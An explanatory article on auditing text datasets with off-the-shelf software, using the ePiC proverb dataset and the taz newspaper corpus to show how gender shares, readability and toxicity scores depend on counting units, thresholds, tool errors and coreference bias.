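# Auditing a text dataset for gender skew, readability and toxicity with off-the-shelf tools

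## What does an automated audit of a text dataset consist of?

In an automated audit of a text dataset, someone runs existing software over the texts to describe them without reading them all. Papers that introduce datasets for natural language processing (NLP) often include a short audit. It may report how often the texts refer to men and to women, how hard they are to read, and whether they contain abuse. The software is usually off-the-shelf, meaning that other people built it and tested it on other data, and the auditors use it unchanged.

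A compact example comes from *ePiC* (Ghosh and Srivastava, 2021), which presents a dataset for testing whether language models can connect a proverb with a story that illustrates it. The researchers collected 250 English proverbs from two websites and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to write short stories, ten per proverb, preferably in under 100 words and without repeating the proverb's wording. For "Prevention is better than cure", one worker described a student who put off his English assignments until the last week. The dataset holds 2,500 stories by 166 workers in the USA, Canada and the UK. The stories average about four sentences, and the most prolific worker wrote 168.

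To check for gender skew, Ghosh and Srivastava ran a coreference pipeline, which groups the mentions in a text that refer to the same person or thing. A mention is a word or phrase such as "Anna", "the doctor" or "she". The pipeline labelled 61% of the mentions male and 39% female. Around 48% of the narratives had mostly male mentions, 26% had mostly female mentions, and the rest had equal numbers of each. The mostly male and mostly female narratives were both about 65 words long.

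The researchers measured language complexity with Flesch reading ease, a formula that combines sentence length and syllables per word into a score that is higher for easier text. The narratives averaged 66.5, which the researchers equate with an eighth- or ninth-grade reading level in American schools. Scores ranged from 112.1 (third grade) down to -41.5 (well beyond a college graduate). They checked for abuse with a hate-speech classifier that Thomas Davidson and colleagues published in 2017, and reported no hate or toxic speech. They also ran a sentiment analyser and found only a weak correlation, 0.35, between the sentiment of a proverb and the average sentiment of its stories.

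Ghosh and Srivastava warn only about the gender figure. In their ethics statement, they write that they would expect a roughly equal ratio in the real world, and that systems that ignore the imbalance might perform better on narratives about male characters than on those about female characters.

### Why authors use software for this

Audits use software partly because human labelling is expensive. Ghosh and Srivastava paid workers 50 cents for each narrative and 25 cents each time they matched phrases in a narrative with phrases in its proverb. At that second rate, labelling every narrative for one more property would have cost $625, with only one person labelling each narrative. They paid people to rate a random sample of 250 narratives on how well the story fitted the proverb, how interesting it was and how fluent it was, and used software to assess gender, reading level and abuse.

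Reading every document is impractical for larger datasets. For *The German Commons*, Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues (2025) assembled 35.78 million German documents for training language models, some of them whole books. At 25 cents a document, having people read each one once would cost almost $9 million. Instead, they sampled 385,467 paragraphs from across their sources and ran four ready-made classifiers on them. One of these grades toxicity from 0 to 7 in five categories, such as religion and violence, and treats grades up to 3 as non-toxic. No paragraph scored above 3 in any category, and they concluded that the corpus contains only minimal amounts of harmful or toxic content. ePiC was audited with the same procedure, on a sample less than 1/150 the size.

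Convenience is another reason people use these tools. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, attribute the popularity of Google's Perspective API, a toxicity-scoring service, partly to the fact that it is free, quick and usable without preparing the text. Mitchell, Luccioni and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Data*, argue for this general kind of measurement. Many measurements of a dataset are fast and automatic, and they let its builders decide which sources to include, document the result and compare it with other datasets. They see the alternative as continuing to train models on data that nobody knows much about.

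*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset come with a standard document describing its composition and recommended uses. ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing service for the main NLP conferences, now requires authors to complete a checklist. It includes questions about how they checked for offensive content and what they documented, such as the demographic groups represented. The guidance mentions checking "with a script" and "manually on a sample", but neither question covers how often the script is wrong. Authors may answer "no" if they justify it, but the service rejects submissions that systematically leave out the relevant information. The completed checklist appears alongside each accepted paper, under a rule in ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025).

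### Scores, thresholds and errors

Toxicity is a broad term for rude, disrespectful or abusive language. Hate speech is a narrower term for attacks on people for belonging to a group, such as a religion or gender. A classifier for either is typically a program trained on examples that people have labelled. It gives each new text a classifier score, often between 0 and 1, which is higher for texts that look more like the abusive examples.

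A score of 0.8 does not by itself mean an 80% chance of abuse. Hartmann and colleagues point out that scores from such classifiers do not generally correspond to how common or severe the abuse is, or to how many people would agree that it is there. To count abusive texts, the auditor has to choose a threshold score above which a text is flagged. Some tools return only a label, using a rule their builders have already fixed.

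Suppose an auditor runs a toxicity classifier with a threshold of 0.5 over 1,000 texts, and people then read every text carefully. The numbers are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Toxic, according to the readers | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not toxic, according to the readers | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the true share of texts that have the property, here 50 toxic texts out of 1,000, or 5%. The flagged rate is the share of all texts that the tool flags, 78 out of 1,000, or 7.8%. Recall is the share of toxic texts that the tool flags, 40 out of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are toxic, 40 out of 78, or about 51%. The false-positive rate is the share of non-toxic texts that the tool flags, 38 out of 950, or 4%.

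People often confuse precision with the false-positive rate because both depend on the same 38 harmless texts flagged by mistake. These texts make up nearly half of everything flagged but only 4% of the harmless texts, because there are so many harmless texts. Overall accuracy is even less informative here, since the tool classifies 952 of 1,000 texts correctly and a tool that never flagged anything would classify 950 correctly.

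If the threshold rises to 0.8, and 25 of the toxic texts and 5 of the others still score above it, precision rises to 83% and the false-positive rate falls to about 0.5%, but recall drops to 50%. The flagged rate falls from 7.8% to 3%, although the texts, the tool and the prevalence are unchanged.

An auditor who runs the software without reading any of the texts sees only the bottom row of the table. To fill in the other rows, the auditor needs to check the tool against a validation sample, which is a set of texts drawn from the audited dataset and labelled by people. Error rates that the tool's builders measured on other data may not carry over to this dataset.

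### What the number is supposed to measure

The table is based on the assumption that careful readers can tell which texts are toxic. They can do so only with a definition in mind, and different definitions would give different rows. This is an old problem in the social sciences, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought the social scientists' way of handling it into the study of computing systems.

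They distinguish a construct, which is the explicitly defined property one wants to measure, from its operationalisation, which is the procedure that turns the construct into a number. Researchers cannot observe constructs such as socioeconomic status directly, so they have to infer them from things they can observe, and every such inference rests on assumptions. Using income to measure socioeconomic status, for example, ranks an artist with a large fortune and a small income too low. Even measuring height involves choices, such as whether to include shoes, and standing height may be the wrong quantity for a person in a wheelchair.

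Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms attributed to computing systems arise from the gap between a construct and its operationalisation. One of their examples is software that American health services use to choose patients for extra care programmes. The programmes are meant for the patients with the greatest needs, but the software predicts costs. Patients who have had poor access to care have cost less than equally sick patients with good access. In one system that other researchers examined, only 18% of the patients selected were Black, and even perfect cost predictions would not have corrected this.

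Construct validity is the degree to which theory and evidence support reading a number as a measure of the construct. Jacobs and Wallach insist that it is always a matter of degree, and they distinguish seven kinds of evidence for it. Face validity, the weakest, is whether the numbers look plausible at all. Content validity is whether the procedure covers the whole construct and nothing else. *We Need to Measure Data Diversity in NLP* (2025) gives an example of incomplete coverage that is close to dataset audits, a measure of dialect diversity that covers only a few of the major dialects. Convergent validity is agreement with other validated measures of the same construct. The other measures must be validated because two tools with the same flaw can agree. Discriminant validity means that the number does not track something it should have little to do with, so a toxicity score that mostly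 tracked text length would lack it.

The remaining kinds of validity concern use. A measure has predictive validity if it predicts related facts that did not go into it, and hypothesis validity if it supports what researchers have good reason to believe about the construct. The two overlap, and some traditions merge them. Consequential validity concerns what happens when people act on the numbers. A measure also needs reliability, which means that the same input gives roughly the same output on another occasion. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher with 26 years' experience who scored 6 out of 100 on an official measure of effectiveness one year and 96 the next.

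Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, add a step that matters for words like "toxicity". They argue that a loose everyday concept needs to be narrowed into a definition tied to observable things before anyone builds or borrows a tool. For instance, text that demeans social groups might become text that likens certain named groups to animals, objects or diseases. People can then debate the definition before they debate the software. The paper also treats classifiers as measuring instruments, and evidence that one is valid in one setting does not automatically transfer to another. This applies to off-the-shelf tools because they are, by definition, used in a new setting.

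NLP researchers do not routinely provide this sort of evidence. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard tests) for language models and found that only 53.4% of the papers presented any evidence of construct validity. In *Position*, Zhao, Andrews and colleagues (2024) examined 135 image and text datasets that their creators called diverse, and found that the creators often left unclear what they meant by diversity or how they had achieved it.

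### Three ways for a figure to go wrong

A figure from an audit can therefore mislead in three ways, which need different remedies. The tool may make mistakes. It may measure something other than what its name suggests. Or the figure may be accurate and measure the right thing, but not support the conclusion someone draws from it.

The most familiar problem is that the tools make mistakes, which the error rates above describe. The direction of these mistakes matters as well as their number. Jacobs and Wallach observe that repeated readings from an unbiased ruler average out to a person's true height, but heights taken from dating websites do not, because both men and women overstate their height, and men do so by more. Similarly, if a coreference pipeline misses female mentions more often than male ones, running it over a million texts will produce a very precise estimate that is still wrong.

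A tool can work correctly and still not measure the right thing. A readability formula, for example, calculates a score from counts of sentences and syllables. Even if the software counts both correctly, the score may not reflect how hard the text is to read. Testing whether it does requires evidence about readers.

For the audit's conclusion, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, distinguish a measurement from its interpretation and from the final claim. The wider the gap between what was measured and what the claim is about, the stronger the evidence has to be. In their example, a system's success on International Mathematical Olympiad problems is decent evidence that it can also answer textbook questions in linear algebra, but much weaker evidence that it reasons like a human expert. A measurement with low validity for the broader claim may still support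 a more modest one.

The gender figure for ePiC can be used to make claims that differ widely in scope. The narrowest is that a particular pipeline labelled 61% of the mentions male, which only describes the software's output. Whether 61% of the mentions really are male depends on the pipeline's errors. Claiming that the stories are mostly about men also requires an account of how mentions relate to characters, and claiming that a system trained on the stories would handle male characters better requires evidence about trained systems.

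## What does a gender share actually count?

A gender share is the proportion of counted units that a tool labels male or female. The 61% that Ghosh and Srivastava report for ePiC is a share of mentions. They might have reported a different number for the same 2,500 narratives if they had counted characters or whole stories, or if they had used a tool that looks only at pronouns or only at names.

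### Four ways of counting one story

Here is an invented story: "Maria asked her grandfather to fix the kitchen tap. He insisted on doing it himself, and he flooded the floor. Alex came from next door with their toolbox and turned off the water. Maria thanked Alex, and her mother mopped up."

The simplest method is to count gendered pronouns. The story has three masculine ones ("He", "himself" and "he") and two feminine ones ("her", twice), so it is 60% male. *ProText* (2026), a benchmark for misgendering in long texts, similarly counts forms of "he", "she" and "they" and excludes nouns such as "husband" and "mother".

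A tool can instead count nouns that convey a person's gender. In this story, those are "grandfather" and "mother", so the male share is 50%. Or it can look up first names in a list of how often each name belongs to men and to women. "Maria" appears twice and counts as female. If the tool skips "Alex" as ambiguous, the male share is 0%. If it assigns every name to its more common gender, and most of the Alexes on record are men, the male share is 50%.

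Coreference resolution first finds the twelve mentions of people and groups them by person. Maria has four ("Maria" and "her", twice each), her grandfather has four, Alex has three and the mother has one. The tool then looks for a gendered word in each group and gives that gender to every mention in the group. This produces four male mentions and five female ones, and leaves Alex's three unlabelled. If the story had also called the grandfather "the old sailor", that mention would count as male too, although nothing in the phrase is masculine.

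| What is counted | Male | Female | Male share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gendered pronouns | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| Gendered person nouns | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| First names (skipping "Alex") | 0 | 2 | 0% |
| Mentions, by coreference | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| Characters, by coreference | 1 | 2 | 33% |

Every count in the table is correct. The shares differ because a person whose actions are described at length gets many pronouns, while a person who appears once, like the mother, may get none. A coreference tool that inferred gender only from pronouns would leave the mother out, and the share of mentions would become 50%.

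All five shares also leave Alex out. With Alex's mentions in the denominator, 33% of the story's mentions are male, 42% are female and 25% are unlabelled. ePiC's 61% and 39% add up to 100%, so they exclude any mentions without a gender label.

### Mentions, characters and stories

In the ePiC audit, the share of mostly male narratives depends on which narratives are counted. They make up 48% of all narratives, but 65% of those with a majority gender, because only 26% of all narratives are mostly female. A story with no gendered mentions would presumably count as balanced, along with stories that mention men and women equally.

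In their ethics statement, Ghosh and Srivastava describe the 61% as a share of "entities", meaning characters. A share of mentions equals a share of characters only if male and female characters get the same number of mentions on average. They report no difference in this average, which supports treating the two shares as equal for ePiC. The two shares differ in the story about the tap, where the man has four mentions and the two women average two and a half.

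The unit also affects how much evidence supports a share. Once the writer chooses a grandfather, "he" and "himself" follow, so the grandfather's four mentions reflect one choice. Stories by the same person may also resemble each other. The 166 ePiC writers averaged 15 stories each, and someone who tends to write about men will probably do so in several of them.

Suppose, for illustration, that each story has eight gendered mentions, or 20,000 in all. The usual 95% margin of error for a proportion p based on n independent observations is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.61 and n = 20,000, it is 0.7 percentage points. If every story mentioned only one gender, each story would count as one observation, and n = 2,500 gives 1.9 points. If each writer wrote about only one gender, n would be 166 and the margin would be at least 7.4 points, because some writers contributed far more stories than others.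 The right margin is between these extremes.

The 61% figure needs a margin of error only when someone uses it as evidence of what such writers generally do. The pipeline processed all 2,500 narratives, so describing them requires no margin. Even a margin of 7.4 points would leave the whole range above 50%.

### A newspaper counted eight ways

Some audits report counts in more than one unit. In *taz2024full*, Urchs, Thurner and colleagues (2025) examined 1.8 million articles that the German newspaper *taz* published between 1980 and 2024. Their software finds the people in an article from their names and from general words such as "mother", merges different forms of the same name, and uses coreference to attach pronouns to each person. It labels people by the pronoun that mainly refers to them and drops anyone without one. Urchs and colleagues count people and mentions separately because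 an article that mentions one woman ten times differs from one that mentions ten men once each.

In a follow-up, *Fair Play in the Newsroom*, Urchs, Thurner and colleagues (2025) also counted quotations and grammatical roles. They treat the subject of a sentence as roughly the person acting and the object as the person acted upon. They count direct quotation separately from paraphrase because direct quotation gives a speaker more authority. These are their counts for 2023.

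| Unit | Women | Men | Male share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 6,892 | 9,194 | 57.2% |
| All mentions | 35,595 | 56,044 | 61.2% |
| Mentions by name | 22,544 | 36,047 | 61.5% |
| Mentions by pronoun | 13,051 | 19,997 | 60.5% |
| Grammatical subjects | 18,625 | 30,303 | 61.9% |
| Grammatical objects | 1,119 | 1,540 | 57.9% |
| Direct quotations | 6,501 | 10,588 | 62.0% |
| Indirect quotations | 2,529 | 4,215 | 62.5% |

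Men were 57% of the people in these articles but had 62% of the quotations, about 1.6 per man and 1.3 per woman. About 72% of each group's quotations were direct that year, so the newspaper was no more likely to paraphrase women than men. Over the whole period, though, Urchs and colleagues found that men appeared more in direct quotation and women more in paraphrase.

The software version affected the gender share at least as much as the choice between counting people and counting mentions. In the 2023 report that accompanies *taz2024full*, men are 53% of the people and 55% of the mentions. In the later paper, they are 57% and 61%, for the same newspaper in the same year. The averages in the earlier report imply that about 10,300 articles contained someone the software could label, close to the 10,019 in the later paper, so the change probably comes mostly from the software. A reader comparing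 figures from the two versions could easily mistake the difference for a change in the newspaper.

### Nouns and pronouns in web text

Counting words from a fixed list is faster than resolving coreference and easier to repeat in other languages. For *The GENDER-GAP Pipeline* (2023), Muller, Alastruey and colleagues built such a list for 55 languages, starting from about 30 English nouns, roughly ten each for masculine, feminine and unspecified gender. The nouns refer to people in general ("man", "woman", "person") or to relatives ("father", "mother", "parent"), and the list contains no pronouns or occupations. Native speakers translated the nouns and added any other forms their language needed. The software splits a text into words, counts the matches for each gender and divides each count by the total number of words. "My mother was a nurse" adds one to the feminine count, for "mother".

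Because the list is so short, most texts contain none of its nouns. On average, between 10% and 13% of samples contained a listed noun, depending on the dataset. In 100,000 English documents from Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, 9.4% contained at least one. Feminine nouns were slightly more common than masculine nouns, at 0.120% of the words compared with 0.115%.

Pronoun counts in similar material give a very different impression. Meta counted pronouns in the English data used to train its Llama 2 language models and found that 75% of documents contained a form of "she", "he" or "they". Of these documents, 28% contained a form of "she", 51% a form of "he" and 86% a form of "they". The last three percentages can't be shares of all documents, because 86% is more than 75%. As shares of all documents, they are about 21%, 38% and 65%. A document was almost twice as likely to contain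 "he" as "she".

Both results can be right, because they describe different collections and would measure different things even on the same one. A news report that refers to a minister only as "the minister" and "he" adds nothing to a count of family and person nouns, while a page of advice for mothers may add a great deal. Muller and colleagues also count every occurrence of a word, whereas Meta counted documents in which a pronoun appears at least once. In Meta's count, a novel with a thousand uses of "he" and one of "she" counts once for each.

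The choice of words can even reverse the direction of the skew within a single corpus. Meta also looked for words that describe people's gender or sex, and found them in 5.9% of the Llama 2 documents. Of those documents, 50% contained "female" and only 39% contained "male". Meta's researchers suggest that this may reflect how language marks the two genders. Writers may specify that one pilot is female but not that another is male, in which case a high count for "female" would be a sign that male is the default.

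Another problem with short lists is that they produce small counts. In the English half of a translation test set drawn from Wikipedia, Muller and colleagues found almost twice as many feminine nouns as masculine ones, 0.121% of words against 0.065%. But the set has only 23,211 words, so the counts are about 28 and 15, and a single article about a queen could account for much of the gap.

### Grammar, meaning and people

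Muller and colleagues distinguish three meanings of "gender". Grammatical gender is a class that a language assigns to its words, including words for things. The Italian *il libro* ("the book"), for example, is masculine. Semantic gender is what a word conveys about a person's gender, as "woman" does in English. The two can conflict, as in the German *Mädchen* ("girl"), which is grammatically neuter but refers to someone female. Social gender belongs to people and depends on cultural norms and on how they understand themselves. Software that reads only text can only infer it from the words that writers chose.

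An auditor can often ignore the distinction in English, which has little grammatical gender, but in Spanish it dominates the result. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Measure Gender Representation Bias*, Derner, Sansalvador de la Fuente and colleagues (2024) compared Spanish and English versions of the same sentences, using two samples of 1,000 sentence pairs from each of four collections. For English, they counted matches with nine male and nine female words, such as "he", "woman" and "boys". For Spanish, they had a language model pick out every noun and pronoun that refers to a person and record its grammatical gender. In one sample of web text, the English sentences contained 16 male words and 15 female ones, while their Spanish counterparts contained 246 masculine words for people and 61 feminine ones.

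Across the four collections, the male-to-female ratio ranged from about 4:1 to 6:1 in Spanish and from 1.07:1 to 3.4:1 in English. Derner and colleagues warn that the gap between the languages should be interpreted cautiously because the methods differ. For example, "the doctor" adds nothing to the English count, but its Spanish translation has to be *el doctor* or *la doctora*.

The Spanish count also includes masculine generics, which *Man Made Language Models?* (2025) defines as masculine forms used as a supposedly neutral default for mixed groups, or for someone whose gender is irrelevant. *Doctores* can mean male doctors or doctors of both sexes, and Derner and colleagues count it as masculine either way. They argue that current guidance in Spanish prefers naming both, as in *doctoras y doctores*, so using the masculine alone leaves women out. The count is a reasonable measure of how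 visible women are in the wording but a poor measure of how many women the text is about, since *doctores* would add to the masculine count even if it referred to the staff of a hospital where most doctors are women.

Some words inflate the feminine count instead. *La persona* ("the person"), for example, is grammatically feminine whoever it refers to. Words with one fixed form for everyone made up 5.8% of the Spanish words for people, and nearly three quarters of them counted as feminine. Leaving them out would have made the ratios even more male. In German, the generic masculine is hard to detect consistently. The two *taz* reports for 2023 flag it in about 31% and 81% of articles.

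English has a similar difficulty with "they". In the story about the tap, "their" refers to one person, but software that only matches words cannot distinguish this from a reference to a crowd. Meta's figure for "they" mixes the two, so it does not measure how often the documents mention nonbinary people. Neopronouns, newly coined pronouns such as "xe", are clearer but rare. Urchs and colleagues searched all 1.8 million *taz* articles for a list of German ones and found them in five. They then restricted the audit to "she" and "he". The audit therefore counts nonbinary people under whichever of those pronouns the newspaper used for them, and it misses those the newspaper referred to only by name.

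### Guessing gender from first names

Audits may use names because they appear where pronouns do not, for example in lists of authors. A name list records how often each name belonged to women and to men in one population, and it may not suit another. *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services* lists several reasons. The same name can be male in one country and female in another, or change over the decades, and writing a name in the Latin alphabet can erase the distinction. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, give the example of "Juan", a man's name in Spanish that is also the Latin spelling of a character common in Chinese women's names.

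Error rates vary widely as a result. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) cites tests in which tools that infer gender or race from names were wrong for 4.6% to 86% of people overall, and for up to 100% of some subgroups. *The Legibility Gap* (2026) checked gender tools on 4.5 million scientists and found that they did substantially worse on East Asian names in Latin letters than on Western names.

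Discarding the uncertain cases creates a new bias. *Performance of name-to-gender inference*, a comparison of three commercial services, found that keeping only confident predictions reduced mistakes among the remaining names but removed disproportionately many people from Asian countries. Their removal can distort the gender share of an international dataset.

Assigning each name to its more common gender has a different flaw. If 60% of people called Miaoran are women, a tool that labels all of them female is wrong about 40% of them, and every error inflates the female count. An auditor who needs only a total can instead add 0.6 to the female count and 0.4 to the male count for each Miaoran. Dong and Wang recommend using such continuous values, provided that the probabilities fit the population being studied. *Any Old Tom, Dick or Harry* (2025), a study of academic citations, avoids labelling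 individuals. It measures how strongly a first name is associated with one gender and treats this as a property of the name, because the person may be an exception.

There is also an ethical objection to predicting the gender of real people. Dong and Wang argue that doing so always restricts people's ability to define their gender for themselves, so a prediction should have no authority over any individual. They still accept that totals can be valid for some purposes. For example, if recruiters discriminate based on names, what matters is the gender a recruiter would assume from the name, and researchers can check that by asking recruiters.

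Fictional characters are a simpler case. Dong and Wang point out that behind a computer-generated image of a person there is no real person whose identity could be mistaken, only the gender that viewers perceive. Much the same applies to the characters in ePiC, although a writer may have had a gender in mind without stating it. The appropriate check on an audit of these stories would be to ask readers what gender they perceive each character to be, with "unclear" as an option.

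### What to compare a share with

Calling 61% a skew requires an expected figure to compare it with. Ghosh and Srivastava expect roughly equal numbers, which is correct for the population. But the stories are not a random sample of the population, because their writers chose whom to write about, so an equal population gives no particular reason to expect equal mentions.

The male share in other English texts is often not 50% either. Using a short word list, Derner and colleagues found that male words made up about 52% of the gendered words in web text, 58% or 59% in speeches from the European Parliament, 59% in articles from the citizen-journalism site Global Voices, and 75% to 78% in news. ePiC's 61% is within this range, but the comparison is rough because they counted specific words and ePiC's figure counts mentions found by coreference. That change alone moved the share in the story about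 the tap from 60% to 44%.

A comparison with similar texts is informative only if the same software counts both. To show that their narratives were well written, Ghosh and Srivastava had people rate about 200 passages from each of two earlier datasets that put quotations in context. They could have run the gender pipeline on those passages too, to see whether ePiC is unusual for its kind.

When a text describes real people, its gender share can also be compared with the share in the group they belong to. Suppose that 70% of a country's ministers are men. A newspaper that takes 70% of its quotations from ministers from men reproduces the make-up of the government, while a share of 85% would add to the imbalance. Comparing the same 70% with half would show how far the coverage is from equality, but not how much of that gap is due to the newspaper and how much to the government.

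ePiC has no such baseline, because its characters are invented and nothing about "Prevention is better than cure" requires a man. That makes half a defensible target for anyone who wants a dataset in which both genders appear equally. It is a choice about what the dataset should be like, though, and Ghosh and Srivastava present it as an expectation about the world. Urchs and colleagues are more explicit when they produce a rebalanced version of the *taz* corpus. They chose a range in which the ratio of women to men could lie anywhere between 0.75 and 1.25, and their software lets other users set different limits.

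### Equal counts and unequal portrayal

Derner and colleagues cite a distinction between language that ignores women, defines them narrowly or depreciates them. A gender share bears only on the first. A collection of 500 stories about male surgeons and 500 equally long stories about female nurses would have a share of 50% by almost any method.

The *taz* audit shows what a gender share leaves out. For 2023, Urchs and colleagues list the ten nouns most associated with men and with women in the sentences about them. The women's list includes the German words for "mother", "children" and "daughter". The men's list includes "president", "party" and "country", but also "son". Equalising the number of men and women would not by itself change these associations. The adjective lists for the two genders largely overlap, so an auditor who looked only at adjectives would have found little difference.

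When Urchs and colleagues rebalanced the corpus, the software removed about 17,800 articles to bring it within the chosen range, all of which mentioned men and no women. The gap between how often men and women were grammatical subjects shrank from around 30 percentage points to about 5. Differences in sentiment and framing remained, and Urchs and colleagues write that fairness cannot be reduced to numerical balance. Deleting articles also changes what a corpus is about, since an article that mentions only men may be a report on a men's football club.

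Many proverbs are about folly and good sense, so a check on ePiC would reveal more if it counted how many of the characters who ignore the advice are men and how many are women, instead of measuring the length of the narratives.

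## How far do coreference errors distort the gender share?

In the counts for the story about the tap, we assumed that every mention had been found and matched to the right person. Software makes mistakes at both steps. Some change the gender share a great deal, and others don't change it at all.

### How the software groups mentions

Many coreference tools use a single neural network for the whole task. *The Elephant in the Coreference Room* (Bourgois and Poibeau, 2025) presents a tool for French novels that works in separate steps, which makes its process easier to follow.

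First, a model marks every mention of a character. In the story about the tap, it should mark "her grandfather" and also the "her" inside it, which refers to Maria.

The software then pairs each mention with earlier ones that might refer to the same person. It considers up to 300 earlier mentions for a name or noun but only up to 30 for a pronoun, because pronouns tend to appear soon after another mention of the same person. In the novels, 95% of pronouns came within seven mentions of the previous reference to the same character.

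A neural network gives each pair of mentions a score between 0 and 1, based on the surrounding words, the distance between them, and features such as gender and number. "He" and "himself" should get a high score, and "Maria" and "himself" a low one. The software links each mention to its highest-scoring candidate, or starts a new group if every candidate scores below 0.5. By the end of the text there should be one group for each character.

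An audit must then assign genders to these groups. Bourgois and Poibeau first label the mentions that reveal a gender by themselves, using a database of French first names and rules for words such as "he" and "Mrs". They then give every mention in a group the gender that most of its labelled mentions have. Another auditor might assign genders differently, and the choice affects which grouping mistakes matter.

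### Which mistakes change the share

Suppose software groups the mentions in the story about the tap, assigns genders by majority, and makes one mistake. The table shows the result for each of five mistakes.

| Mistake | Male mentions | Female mentions | Male share of mentions | Male share of characters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 4 | 5 | 44% | 33% |
| Splits the grandfather into two men | 4 | 5 | 44% | 50% |
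| Merges the mother with Maria | 4 | 5 | 44% | 50% |
| Misses "himself" | 3 | 5 | 38% | 33% |
| Merges the mother with the grandfather | 5 | 4 | 56% | 50% |
| Merges Alex with the grandfather | 7 | 5 | 58% | 33% |

When the software confuses two people of the same gender or splits one person in two, it distorts the share of characters but not the share of mentions. The share of mentions changes when the software misses a mention, gives it the wrong gender, or assigns a gender to someone whose gender the text doesn't specify, such as a person called Alex. Even these mistakes can cancel out over a whole dataset, for example if the software misses a tenth of the male mentions and a tenth of the female ones.

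Coreference errors usually distort the gender share little in texts that refer to people mostly by pronoun. One ePiC narrative is about a woman whose fiancé keeps finding excuses not to set a wedding date. It refers to the two of them eight times, with five feminine pronouns and three masculine ones. An auditor who takes the gender from each pronoun will get 38% male, however badly the software groups the pronouns. But if the auditor gives every mention in a group the group's majority gender, merging the couple into one person would make all eight mentions female.

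### The tests of 2018

In 2018, three groups of researchers tested whether coreference tools handle men and women equally well. They had reason to doubt it, because many of these tools were trained on OntoNotes, a collection of news, conversations and other texts with coreference marked by hand. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, found that over 80% of the entities referred to with a gendered pronoun in OntoNotes are male. Mentions of men were also more than twice as likely as mentions of women to include a job title.

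Zhao and colleagues wrote 3,160 test sentences, called WinoBias. Each sentence mentions two people by occupation only and includes a pronoun that refers to one of them. An invented example in the same style is "The mechanic phoned the receptionist because she had found the fault." Here "she" refers to the mechanic, but most receptionists are women and very few mechanics are. The researchers compared sentences like this one with sentences in which the pronoun refers to the person who fits the stereotype.

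They scored the tools with F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R) and is high only when both are high. Three tools of different designs scored an average of 21.1 points lower on sentences that went against the stereotype than on those that followed it. On sentences that required knowledge of the world, such as the one about the mechanic, the best tool of the time scored 76.0 when the sentence followed the stereotype and 49.4 when it didn't.

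This gap is between stereotyped and unstereotyped sentences, so it does not show that the tools miss more women than men. If a tool links "she" to the receptionist instead of the mechanic, the example still has two female mentions and one without a gender. The mistake matters more for an audit that reports gender by occupation, because the tool counts the receptionist as female and leaves the mechanic without a gender.

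In *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018), Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues tested more directly for a difference between the genders. They wrote 120 sentence templates, called Winogender, each with an occupation, another participant and a pronoun. Changing "he" to "she" should never change who the pronoun refers to, and 94.9% of crowdworkers' responses matched the intended answer. A rule-based tool gave different answers for "he" and "she" in 68% of the sentence pairs, and a neural one did so in 13%.

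All three tools that Rudinger and colleagues tested linked "he" to the occupation more often than "she". The rule-based tool linked 72% of masculine pronouns and 29% of feminine ones, and the neural tool linked 87% and 80%. An audit would therefore be more likely to record no gender for a surgeon referred to as "she" than for one referred to as "he". For managers, an extreme case, none of the three tools linked "she" to the occupation in the test. Women were 38.5% of American managers, but only about 5% of the mentions of managers in a word list that many such tools used.

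The third test, from *Mind the GAP* (Webster, Recasens and colleagues, 2018), used real sentences from Wikipedia instead of invented ones. It contained 8,908 pairs of a pronoun and a name, with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns, and people judged whether the two referred to the same person. The best off-the-shelf tool had an F1 of 67.7 for masculine pronouns and 60.0 for feminine ones.

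Part of this gap comes from the passages, which had more other names near feminine pronouns. Picking a name at random therefore also scored lower for feminine pronouns, with an F1 of 39.3 against 43.6 for masculine ones. This disadvantage disappeared when Webster and colleagues restricted the choice to the two names in question. They also found that the tools had low recall, often failing to link a pronoun to the right name. An unlinked "she" can still count as one female mention, but the audit won't count the name as female if the tool has no other clue to its gender.

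### Test sentences and ordinary prose

*WINOPRON* (Gautam, Steuer and colleagues, 2024) identifies faults in the Winogender templates. Of the 120 templates, 89 use subject forms such as "he" and only four use object forms such as "him". Some paired templates differ in more than their endings, so a tool might find the answer from an unintended clue. Other templates have typos or do not work with singular "they".

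Gautam and colleagues wrote a corrected set of 360 templates, with equal numbers of subject, object and possessive pronoun forms. F1 fell by an average of 10 points across the nine models they tested, and by 21 points for one model. Object forms were the hardest. A model could also be biased with "him" but not with "his", so the original test, which treated all forms as equivalent, could not fully measure a model's bias. Two specialised coreference tools did little better than chance on singular "they", which is a problem for audits that try to count nonbinary characters.

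Even a corrected set of templates cannot be used to estimate how often ordinary texts contain sentences this difficult. The researchers deliberately removed most of the clues that usually identify a person, such as a first name or an earlier pronoun. Zhao and colleagues also tested what happens when those clues are present. They replaced the names in part of OntoNotes with neutral codes, then swapped the genders throughout. The neural tool's F1 fell only from 66.4 to 65.9, and another tool's fell by one point. The neural tool had done far worse on unstereotyped WinoBias sentences, so a tool can have a large gap on test sentences and a small one on ordinary text.

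The swapping experiment is limited because it reports an overall F1, not separate figures for men and women. Rudinger and colleagues say their test can demonstrate bias but not prove its absence. Similarly, doing well on a single collection of news and conversation does not prove that a tool is unbiased.

### From error rates to a gender share

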